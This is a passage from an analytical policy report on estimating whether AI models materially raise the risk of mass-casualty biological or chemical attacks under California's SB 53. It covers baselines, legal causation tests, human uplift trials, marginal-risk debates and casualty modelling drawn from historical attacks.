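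A state may hardly need the model, which weakens the case for assuming the strongest plausible attacker. People who favour that assumption point out that models can be stolen and that a state could do the most harm. Suppose a state would attempt an attack once in 1,000 years, with a 50% chance of causing 20,000 casualties, and a model raised that chance to 52% (illustrative figures again). The expected toll would rise from 10 to 10.4 casualties a year. For the skilled groups, the model adds 6.25 casualties a year, although the state's attack is 40 times as large as theirs. An assessor who considered only the size of the attack would overstate the model's part in it.

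Assessing every tier avoids these problems, but it takes more work and more guesses. It also fits SB 53 best, because a material risk from any foreseeable attacker meets the definition. With the illustrative figures for all three groups, the model raises the yearly chance of an incident with more than 50 casualties from about 2.55% to 3.8%, and almost all of the increase comes from the skilled groups.

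A developer should publish the result for each tier of attacker skill as well as the total. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a low total means every kind of attacker poses little risk, or the developer assumed the dangerous ones would almost never try. The assessor also shouldn't treat the tiers as fixed, since a model might give a novice some of the abilities of a skilled group. If tests show this, the assessor should raise the novice's casualty figure as well as the chance of success.

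## Setting the baseline and judging material contribution

A poisoning that injures 60 people with a model's help might have injured the same 60 without it. To judge whether a model would materially contribute to harm, as SB 53 requires, an assessor has to estimate the harm with the model and the harm without it, which is the baseline. The difference is the uplift. The statute doesn't specify what to assume about the world without the model, so the developer has to decide.

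### Four baselines

The world without the model could mean at least four things:

- **No AI at all.** Attackers have only what they had before chatbots existed, so an analyst can start from the record of past attacks.
- **The public internet.** Attackers have today's search engines, scientific papers, forums and videos, but no language model. Most experiments give these tools to the control group.
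- **Other companies' models.** Attackers can also use anything that rivals have released, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
- **The developer's own previous model.** Attackers have everything already on the market, including the version that the new model will replace.

Suppose the chance of an incident with more than 50 casualties is 0.8% a year once a new model is available. The table compares this with an illustrative risk under each baseline.

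| Baseline | Yearly risk without the new model | Increase | Relative risk | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 0.35% | 0.45 points | 2.3 | 56% |
| Public internet | 0.5% | 0.3 points | 1.6 | 37.5% |
| Other companies' models | 0.7% | 0.1 points | 1.14 | 12.5% |
| Own previous model | 0.75% | 0.05 points | 1.07 | 6% |

Relative risk is the risk with the model divided by the risk without it. The attributable share is the increase in risk divided by the risk with the model, which is the proportion of incidents that would not happen without the model. The model is the same in every row, but the increase in risk is nine times as large in the top row as in the bottom one.

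The easiest comparison for a developer is with its own previous model, because it can run the same tests on both. But this comparison can miss a large total increase that builds up in small steps. Suppose the yearly risk without AI is 0.2%, and each new model raises it by 15% over the model before (again, illustrative figures). A company that reacted only to increases above 20% would never react, even though the risk would double by the fifth release and triple to about 0.61% by the eighth. The same thing can happen when two companies take turns releasing models and each compares its new model with the other's latest. Comparing every model with one fixed baseline, such as the public internet without language models, shows the total increase.

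### Rival models under California's definition

SB 53's exclusion for public information gives some guidance on the baseline. In AGORA's copy of the act, the exclusion applies only if the information is available "from a source other than a foundation model". Suppose two companies' models both explain a difficult step in making a weapon, and no book, paper or website does. Neither company can use the exclusion, because the only other source is a foundation model. A developer also can't qualify by pointing to its own earlier model.

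The law firm Goodwin's summary of the act lists publicly accessible information among the exclusions but omits the words about foundation models. A developer relying on the summary might conclude that its model's answer is excluded because a rival's model gives a similar one.

For information, California's text points towards the public internet as the baseline. Some cases are still unclear. If somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, although the information came from one. A model might also combine facts from 50 papers into a plan that suits the user's equipment. Since the plan itself was not public, a court would have to decide whether it is "substantially similar" in form to the published facts, as the exclusion requires.

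The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't apply to an AI agent that carries out a cyberattack itself. It also doesn't settle whether a model materially contributed to the harm. A developer could concede that the exclusion doesn't apply and still argue that its model made no difference, because the attacker would have got the same help from a rival model. The act doesn't expressly rule out that argument, but the legislature took care to keep rival models out of the exclusion, and it would be odd to read "materially" as letting developers rely on them anyway.

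### The FRONTIER Act's change of wording

The federal FRONTIER Act keeps California's exclusion, including the words about foundation models. But the July text from the US House of Representatives replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available", and the new phrase has no exception for foundation models. If anyone can download a rival's model that gives the same help, a developer could argue, without relying on the exclusion, that the help is publicly available and that its own model therefore falls outside the weapons clause.

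A court might reject that argument because it would give the exclusion's careful wording little effect in weapons cases. The developer could reply that the bill uses "information" in one place and "assistance" in another, and that courts usually assume different words have different meanings. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to the weapons clause.

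The new phrase also creates a timing problem. Once a company releases a model to everyone, the model's own help is publicly available, so no released model could meet the definition. To avoid that result, the assessor has to consider what was available before the release. The assessor should also check what a rival's model does in practice. If it refuses dangerous requests and attackers can't get around the refusals, its help with those requests isn't publicly available, however many people use the model.

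Dropping "expert-level" widens the clause in another respect, because fairly basic help could count if it was not already public.

### What "materially contribute" might mean

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute", so a court would probably look to the tests of causation in tort law. Under the usual but-for test, conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test works badly when two causes are each enough on their own. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire that a railway had started may have merged with another fire before reaching the plaintiff's property. If either fire alone would have destroyed the property, neither would count as a cause under a strict but-for test. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed liability if the railway's fire was a material or substantial element in the damage.

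Courts developed this idea into the substantial-factor test, which California uses. The state's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. In most cases, conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so California's test usually includes the but-for test.

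In toxic injury cases, a claimant may be able to show that a chemical raises the rate of a disease but not that it caused one particular illness, so some courts apply a statistical rule. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law held that plaintiffs relying on statistical evidence had to show that a morning-sickness drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. If a drug exactly doubles the risk, half of the cases among people who took it would have happened anyway. Above that point, the drug is more likely than not the cause of any one case. Other courts treat doubling as less decisive, particularly when there is other evidence about the individual.

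The public-internet row of the table shows how these tests can give different results. The model raises the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.8%, which is an increase of 0.3 percentage points, a relative risk of 1.6, and an attributable share of 37.5%.

| Test | Result for a rise from 0.5% to 0.8% |
|---|---|
| But-for cause, more likely than not | Not met by the statistics alone: the chance that the model made the difference in any one incident is 37.5% |
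| Substantial factor | Probably met if a more-than-trivial contribution is enough; doubtful if the claimant must also show that the harm would not have happened anyway |
| Doubling of risk | Not met: the relative risk is 1.6 |

Evidence about a particular attack could change the but-for result. For example, chat logs might show that the attacker had been stuck for months until the model solved the problem.

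SB 53 concerns future incidents, however, and these tests are mostly for assigning blame after one has happened. At these rates, there would be about eight incidents over 1,000 years, three of them only because of the model. It might be impossible to tell which three, but a rule about proving the cause of a single injury is a poor reason to leave them out of a forecast.

The doubling test also gives strange results when the background risk changes. If the risk without the model were 0.2%, an increase of 0.3 percentage points would more than double it. If it were 5%, the same increase would give a relative risk of only 1.06. The model would cause the same number of extra incidents in both cases, but the developer would pass the test more easily when the background risk is higher.

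A reading closer to "more than trivial" therefore seems the best fit for SB 53. British courts have read a similar phrase, "materially contributed", that way. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish foundry worker had inhaled harmful dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one. The House of Lords held the employer liable because dust from that source had materially contributed to his disease, meaning its contribution was more than negligible. The decision doesn't bind California courts.

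Under this reading, a model can contribute materially to incidents that would have happened without it. Attackers might use it substantially in five of the eight incidents but need it in only three. The yearly risk of an incident with a material contribution would then be 0.5%, while the uplift would be 0.3 percentage points. The assessor should report both figures, and would still have to judge whether a risk of that size is "material".

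### The laboratory trial

The illustrative case assumes the rise in risk. Researchers have tried to measure it, mostly by giving some volunteers a model and others only the internet. One of the people behind the largest laboratory trial explains in a post published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

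For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

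On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The relative success rate was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI reducing success by about three-quarters, making no difference or more than doubling it.

Other measures looked better for AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis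 after seeing the low completion rates, it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The trial was too small for the success rates it found. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a 1.6-fold increase from 6.6% would require about 780 people in each group, about ten times as many as took part. The trial therefore can't rule out the increase in the illustrative case, even for the 2025 models it tested.

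The trial also left out parts of a real attack. Participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately. AI might have helped more with the omitted parts, or those parts might have stopped nearly everyone.

### Results from computer tasks and written plans

Models help much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of questions and computer tasks, some with a 13-hour limit. Novices with 2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and even the low end of the 95% interval (2.63 to 6.87) is more than double. Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat those scores on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests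 that the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

An attack needs more than correct answers, so a fourfold increase in accuracy doesn't mean a fourfold increase in risk. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video teaches physical techniques better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials of novices could understate the uplift for the moderately skilled groups that matter most to the threshold.

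Written attack plans fall between questions and laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some used only the internet, some used an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

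Under the study's definition of "material uplift", the model had to improve a score by a statistically significant amount, and by at least 10% of the score's range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this definition. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a second round of tests the radiological plans no longer met it.

Gupta and colleagues fixed their rule in advance, which makes it harder for a developer to explain away an unwelcome result. But the rule suits quality scores better than small probabilities. If experts thought a model raised a plan's chance of causing mass casualties from 2% to 11%, the nine-point increase would not count as material, even though the chance would be more than five times as high. The experts also had to guess whether each plan would work, since nobody could carry one out.

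### From laboratory skill to the risk of an outbreak

Even a precise laboratory result would not give the yearly risk of an attack. Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to connect the two in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

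The respondents first predicted the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, forecasting 30% and 40%. An assessor who asks a few specialists how much a model would help a novice should expect errors of this size.

They also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the results. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

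In the second survey, respondents imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%, slightly more than double the original 0.3%, although the AI group's success rate was five times the internet group's. An attacker has to do much more than complete three laboratory tasks, and some outbreaks would happen without AI. An assessor who used a laboratory result directly as the relative risk would probably overstate the model's effect.

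The survey measures opinion, and the outbreak it covers is 2,000 times as deadly as the smallest that could pass the statutory threshold. Smaller attacks might depend on laboratory skill differently.

### Why results for older models don't settle the question

Participants in the laboratory trial mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Companies had replaced these with more capable ones by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session. Any large laboratory trial will have this problem, because it takes months to run and analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

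Higher test scores also don't guarantee that newer models provide large uplift. Models already outscored experts in 2025, yet novices still struggled in the laboratory. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected slow change, with a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. But they had badly misjudged the first trial, and models may improve faster than they expect.

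The most recent human trial, described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), was much smaller. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, the company's new open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero and one Kimi user scored 56. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material biological uplift.

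That conclusion goes further than the design allows. The low scores are mildly reassuring, but every group used a model, so the trial can't show how much either model added. It also involved no laboratory work. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Until a company or research group completes such a trial with 2026 models, a developer can't cite Hong and colleagues' trial as proof that a current model adds little, though critics can't assume it adds a lot either.

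### The argument over marginal risk

Reflection AI judges releases by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, so it compared Beam with a rival. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out an influential version of this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that many studies of misuse showed that a model could produce dangerous material but didn't check whether an attacker could find it elsewhere. In their framework, researchers identify the threat, then consider the existing risk and defences, the evidence of added risk, how easily society could defend against it, and the assumptions behind their conclusions.

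It is hard to object to including published information in the baseline, since a model that only repeats a library book gives an attacker very little. People disagree more about whether to include other AI models. Reflection AI does, rating a risk as "Limited" if a model makes no material difference relative to comparable open-weight models. It gave Beam that rating for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

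The argument for including rivals' models in the baseline is that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can download an equally capable one. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so its contribution to risk is probably permanent. Withholding the new model would also deprive researchers and businesses of its benefits. Reflection AI adds that open models let outsiders look for weaknesses and make the systems safer.

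Critics reply that every developer can use the same excuse. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models, including its own, on practical knowledge of dangerous human pathogens. Beam scored highest, at 61%, and all 13 beat the experts' reference score of 31%. If each developer compared its model with the other 12, none would find much marginal risk, even if the 13 together had made an attack considerably easier. The excuse also gives companies an incentive to wait until someone less careful releases a model first.

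OpenAI adopted a qualified version of the excuse in the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make it harder to use a rival's release as a pretext, although OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

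SB 53 may not cover Beam. Beam's reported size and training data imply that its initial training took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, far below the statute's threshold of 10^26, although later training would add to that. A covered company would take a legal risk by relying only on a comparison like Reflection AI's, because rival models don't count under California's exclusion.

Such a company could publish its results measured against both rival models and the public internet. In the illustrative table, the new model adds 0.1 points to the yearly risk when attackers already have other companies' models, and 0.3 points when they have only the internet. The company can use the smaller figure to judge how much good holding the model back would do. The larger figure is closer to what California's definition covers, and it would not shrink because a competitor had recently released a similar model.

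## Estimating casualties from biological and chemical attacks

Uplift figures describe how much a model changes the chance of an attack. To compare a scenario with the statutory threshold, an assessor also has to estimate how many people the attack would kill or seriously injure. Biological and chemical attacks on civilians are rare, so analysts usually simulate them. Most existing simulations were meant to help governments plan medical supplies and defences. Estimates for nearly the same attack can differ by a factor of ten or more.

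### How a casualty model works

A casualty model is a chain of calculations, each of which uses the result of the one before:

1. Release: how much of the agent escapes, and in what condition.
2. Exposure: how many people it reaches, which depends on the weather, the buildings and where people are at the time.
3. Dose and response: how much each person takes in, and the chance that a dose of that size causes illness or death.
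4. Spread: for a contagious disease, how many other people each patient infects.
5. Treatment: how soon doctors recognise what has happened, and how many patients they can treat.

Low doses can greatly affect a casualty estimate because far more people usually receive a low dose than a high one. Suppose an attack gives 100 people a high dose, with a 50% chance of serious illness, and 10,000 people a very low one. If the low dose has a 1% chance of causing serious illness, the expected total is 150 casualties, 50 from the high dose and 100 from the low one. If the low dose is harmless, the expected total is 50, which does not meet a threshold of "more than 50".

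Scientists can't test lethal agents on people, and accidents rarely leave good measurements, so the effect of low doses is often unknown. Wilkening (2006), in *Sverdlovsk revisited*, compared four models of how people respond to anthrax, a bacterial disease that people can catch by inhaling spores. According to CISAC, the Stanford research centre where he worked, data from a Soviet accident and from animal experiments let him reject two of the four. For the same hypothetical release in Washington, D.C., one of the remaining models predicted about 4,000 infections and the other about 50,000. He recommended using both until better data showed which was more accurate. Later, *Physiological Responses to a Single Low-Dose of Bacillus anthracis Spores* reported that experts still had no technical consensus on the question, although anthrax is among the most studied agents.

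For a contagious disease, analysts use the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. If an attack infects ten people and each patient infects an average of 0.8 others, the outbreak dies out after about 50 cases in total. At 0.9, the total is about 100. Above 1, the outbreak tends to grow until immunity, medicine or changes in people's behaviour stop it. Nobody can measure this number in advance for a disease that has never circulated, and it changes once people know about the outbreak.

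The inputs that most affect a casualty estimate depend on the agent. For anthrax, the weather, the body's response to low doses and the speed of treatment can each change the estimated toll severalfold. For a contagious agent, the most important inputs are usually the reproduction number and the speed of the public response. For a chemical, most of the uncertainty comes from how much of it reaches people and how many people are nearby, since treatment often comes too late to help those worst affected.

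### Three sets of American estimates

The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1993) estimated that a single anthrax attack on a city could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, and an attack with the nerve agent sarin between 300 and 8,000. Each range covers three kinds of weather and population densities from 3,000 to 10,000 people per square kilometre. The estimated deaths vary by a factor of roughly three with density and about seven to ten with weather.

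The office assumed that the people attacked had no protection and that the attacker delivered the agent very efficiently. It called these assumptions "somewhat arbitrary" and used the results to compare types of weapon in a report mainly about the spread of weapons between states. Wilson's *Biological Terrorism* later presented the anthrax range as an early warning about terrorism, but terrorists would be much less likely to achieve the efficiency that the office assumed.

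*Emergency response to an anthrax attack* (Wein, Craft and Kaplan, 2003) paid much more attention to treatment. It combined models of how spores spread and how people fall ill with a model of the queues for antibiotics and hospital care. According to CIDRAP News' *Advance distribution of antibiotics called key to combating anthrax attack* (2003), the hypothetical attack infected 1.49 million people in an urban area of 10.8 million and killed 123,400, assuming the public health response began after 48 hours.

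Changing only the medical response greatly changed the number of deaths. Removing the wait for antibiotics cut deaths by almost half. Adding 8,500 medical staff and sorting patients by age and symptoms cut deaths by 90%. If nobody had to wait for hospital care, fewer than 300 people would die, though that would require 75 times as many trained hospital workers. A casualty estimate for an attack therefore depends partly on how well hospitals are expected to cope.

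Wilkening's hypothetical release was about the same size as the one in this study, but his two models predicted between 4,000 and 50,000 infections, 30 to 370 times fewer than this study's 1.49 million. The size of a release is therefore a poor guide to the number of infections by itself. The studies used different cities and different models of exposure and response, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

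The US government's National Planning Scenarios, a set of 15 hypothetical disasters, gave emergency planners shared figures to prepare for. The table compares two official lists. One is a 2005 Congressional Research Service summary, which Brookings (2016) reproduces. The other is in *Adapting Community Call Centers for Crisis Support*, a guide from AHRQ, a federal health research agency.

| Scenario | 2005 summary | AHRQ version |
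|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 13,000 deaths and injuries | 13,000 deaths and injuries |
| Plague | 2,500 deaths, 7,000 injuries | 6,000 illnesses, deaths unknown |
| Contaminated food | 300 deaths, 400 in hospital | 500 deaths, 650 in hospital |
| Blister agent at a football stadium | 150 deaths, 70,000 in hospital | 150 deaths, 70,000 in hospital |
| Nerve agent in three office buildings | 6,000 deaths, 350 injuries | 5,700 deaths, 300 injuries |
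| Attack on a chlorine tank | 17,500 deaths, 100,000 in hospital | 17,500 deaths, 100,000 in hospital |

Every attack in the table is well above the statutory threshold, partly because the scenarios assume that the attack succeeds. Planners made this assumption because they wanted to know how many hospital beds and shelters a serious attack would require. In the nerve agent scenario, 95% of the people in the buildings die. A developer could use these scenarios to describe what a successful attack might do, but not to estimate how often an attempt would succeed.

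### What happened in Tokyo, in the American mail and at Sverdlovsk

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on Tokyo subway trains. They killed 14 people, counting a woman who died of her injuries in 2020, and hospitals saw 5,510 patients. The death toll is far below the lowest Office of Technology Assessment estimate for sarin, although the attackers struck crowded trains at rush hour. Aum had money and trained scientists, and had already tried and failed several times to cause mass casualties with biological agents.

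In 2001 someone sent letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Twenty-two people became infected and five died, so the attack would have fallen short of the statutory threshold even if every infection had counted as a serious injury. But it differed considerably from the attacks in the simulations. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests the sender may not have wanted as many deaths as possible. Health officials also offered antibiotics to thousands of people who might have inhaled spores, which probably prevented some cases.

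In April 1979, anthrax spores accidentally escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of about 1.2 million people. CISAC estimates that 80 to 100 people were infected and at least 70 died, enough to pass the threshold. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) found that most victims lived or worked in a narrow zone between the facility and the southern edge of the city. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told Frontline that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown the other way. His figure is a guess, but the wind's direction clearly determined who inhaled the spores.

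These three tolls are fair evidence against treating the simulated figures as forecasts of an average attempt. The simulations mostly describe attacks that work, while the historical record includes poor execution, limited aims and prompt treatment. An assessor who multiplies the expected number of attempts by the toll of a perfect attack will overstate the harm.

The comparison is much weaker evidence of how bad a successful attack would be. Suppose, for illustration, that one attack in ten works as planned and kills thousands, while the other nine each kill fewer than 100 people. The chance that none of three attacks works as planned is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. So three attacks would probably all have modest tolls even if the estimate of thousands were exactly right. The record also can't show what Aum might have done with better technical advice, which is the question an AI developer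 has to answer.

### Homeland Security's bioterrorism model

The US government has tried to combine probabilities and casualties in one calculation. In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of biological threats, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006. It covered the intentional release of 28 biological agents. It used an event tree to model each attack, from the attackers' decision to the consequences, and experts supplied probabilities for the branches. DHS used the results to sort the agents into priority groups.

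The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the method. In its 2008 report, the council's committee identified mathematical errors and recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had fixed the assessment's deficiencies.

Some of the criticism concerned false precision. The part of the model that calculated illness divided the population into susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered people, and needed more detail than the data supported for any of the agents. The committee advised DHS to use the simplest model consistent with existing knowledge.

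The committee also objected to asking experts for a range of probabilities at each branch of the tree. If an expert thinks the chance of success is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, an analyst can use 20% and get the same average result. This simplification works when doubts about different steps are independent, which they were not in the earlier software example.

DHS reported each agent's risk relative to the others, without the figure needed to convert these scores into absolute terms. Suppose three agents score 60, 30 and 10. A reader can tell that the first is six times as risky as the third, but not whether 60 stands for six expected deaths or 60,000, and so can't use the scores to apply a threshold of 50 people. The committee said decision-makers needed some sense of the magnitude of both probability and harm, though it didn't demand exact numbers.

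The most basic objection was that DHS treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like storms or earthquakes. Terrorists can see what defences exist and choose their attack accordingly. Suppose two agents would each kill 1,000 people, attackers are equally likely to use either, and a new vaccine makes one harmless. With fixed probabilities, the expected toll falls from 1,000 to 500. If the attackers know about the vaccine, they use the other agent and the toll stays at 1,000.

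The committee therefore wanted the model to calculate the attackers' choice instead of taking it as an input from experts. It accepted that experts could estimate such choices, but called it a "daunting task" because they would have to consider the defences, the attackers' resources and many other facts at once. The alternatives it proposed included game theory, in which each side chooses its best response to the other. Those methods also require the analyst to assume what the attackers want and how much they know, which would have been hard to do in advance for Aum or the sender of the anthrax letters. The committee's criticism still applies to AI safeguards, since a filter that blocks help with one biological or chemical agent may lead an attacker to ask about another.

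DHS replied in public that it greatly valued the review and would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions, which left the department to decide which ones qualified. It had also written a detailed technical response, DHS (2008), to a draft it received that January. By 2012, DHS had built the models and experts had reviewed them, but it was still unclear how the results should be used. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that DHS give officials more specific guidance on using its biological, chemical and related risk assessments.

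### Contagious agents, chemicals and a threshold of 50

A successful attack with a contagious agent that spreads well would nearly always cause more than 50 casualties. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of starting an epidemic, and 95% of such epidemics pass that threshold. The probability of passing it is then 0.95% per attempt. Raising the average toll from 5,000 to 500,000 would hardly change this probability, because most of these epidemics already cause more than 50 casualties, but doubling the chance of starting an epidemic would double it. An assessor who only needs to compare the scenario with the statutory threshold should therefore spend most of the effort on estimating the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic.

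An attack can be counted as a success only if the disease spreads after the first infection. In a simple random model with a reproduction number of 1.5, an outbreak that starts with one patient has about a 40% chance of dying out on its own, because that patient, or the few people they infect, may not pass it on. Assessors can also overstate the risk by assuming that every biological agent is contagious. The anthrax letters, for example, caused 22 infections but no epidemic.

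Chemical attacks are more often close to the threshold, and whether those attacks cross it may depend on the meaning of "serious injury", which SB 53 doesn't define. After the 1995 sarin attack, Tokyo hospitals classed 17 patients as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as moderately ill, with vision problems. The ranges below allow for possible overlap between the 14 deaths and the hospital figures.

| Who counts | Total | More than 50? |
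|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 14 | No |
| Deaths and critical patients | 17–31 | No |
| Deaths, critical and severe patients | 54–68 | Yes |
| Deaths and all patients who were at least moderately ill | 1,038–1,052 | Yes |

The attack is one of the best-known acts of chemical terrorism, and it exceeds the threshold by as few as four people if severe cases count. A California court might borrow from the state's criminal law, which defines serious bodily injury as "a serious impairment of physical condition" and gives examples such as loss of consciousness. Most of the critical and severe patients would probably qualify. It is less clear whether patients with temporary vision problems would. An assessor could avoid some of this difficulty by reporting deaths, severe injuries and milder injuries separately.

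The definition of serious injury also changes the probability that a future attack passes the threshold. In the illustrative chemical attack used earlier, the median was 15 casualties and about 21% of outcomes passed the threshold of 50. If a broader definition tripled the number of casualties in every outcome, the median would be 45 and about 47% would pass, even though the attack and the model's contribution to it would be the same.

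### Asking experts for numbers

When records and simulations are insufficient, assessors ask experts, who often disagree widely. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 0.8%, and the median biorisk expert put it at 3%. For human extinction from the same cause, the median was 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among biorisk experts.

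The biorisk experts expected more biological attacks that killed at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did, but fewer that killed at least 100,000. An assessor who asked only about the largest disasters could therefore misjudge which group was more worried about attacks nearer the statutory threshold. The safest course is to ask directly about harm above 50 casualties, and then about several higher levels.

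Structured elicitation is designed to reduce errors that come from the way people answer. The rounds of estimates and discussion in SaferAI's cyberattack work follow a procedure Murray and colleagues call IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts answer privately before and after the discussion, which makes it harder for one senior or confident person to sway everyone else's estimates. Asking for a range as well as a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

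Anterola and colleagues say this structure matters more for biology than for cyberattacks because there is no database of biological attacks. They recommend panels that include specialists in biological weapons, people who work in biodefence, and biosecurity experts who can connect test scores with real-world uplift. A virologist may know whether an experiment would work but have little idea how a terrorist group makes decisions or how quickly a city could hand out antibiotics.

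Calibration questions, which have known answers, help an analyst judge how far to trust each expert's ranges. For example, the analyst could ask how many people went to hospital after each of several past chemical accidents. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true answer. If only 10 do, the ranges are much too narrow. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on these questions.

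The rule for combining expert estimates can change the result a lot. Suppose three experts put the chance of more than 50 casualties at 2%, 10% and 50%. The simple average is about 21%, and the median is 10%. If the experts were weighted 60%, 30% and 10% based on their calibration scores, the average would be 9.2%. A developer should therefore choose the rule before seeing the estimates, and publish each expert's estimate. Calibration scores have limits, because an expert who is good at judging past accidents can still be wrong about an attack that has never happened.

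Even a large panel of experts needs precise questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who estimated how severe the harm from different AI risks might be over five years. Because the study covered many kinds of harm, it put them on a common scale, and it acknowledges that it is hard to decide how many deaths would equal something like systematic voter suppression. The resulting severity estimates may be useful for ranking risks, but they don't give the number of casualties to expect.

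### Estimates made for AI risk

A few researchers have tried to link the abilities of AI models to casualties. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a case in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also performs strongly in a study of operational planning. The paper concludes that, in this case, the yearly chance of a lone terrorist causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

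GovAI's model divides bioterrorism into stages with six parameters. The parameter estimates draw on past attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. Separate estimates are easier to check than a single overall guess, although several still depend on judgement.

The paper equates the result to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. If the 10,000 deaths come from the extra 0.5 percentage points of risk, the average epidemic kills about 2 million people. The dollar figure equals $12 million per death, so it probably includes a monetary value for lives. Analysts often compare policies this way, but the value of lives wouldn't count towards the $1 billion threshold, which covers only property.

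For a casualty threshold of 50, the yearly probability of an epidemic is more useful than the average death toll. If the average toll were 200,000 instead of 2 million, expected deaths would fall by 90%, but the chance of an epidemic would still rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. A developer who disputed only the casualty figure probably wouldn't change whether the scenario counts as a catastrophic risk.

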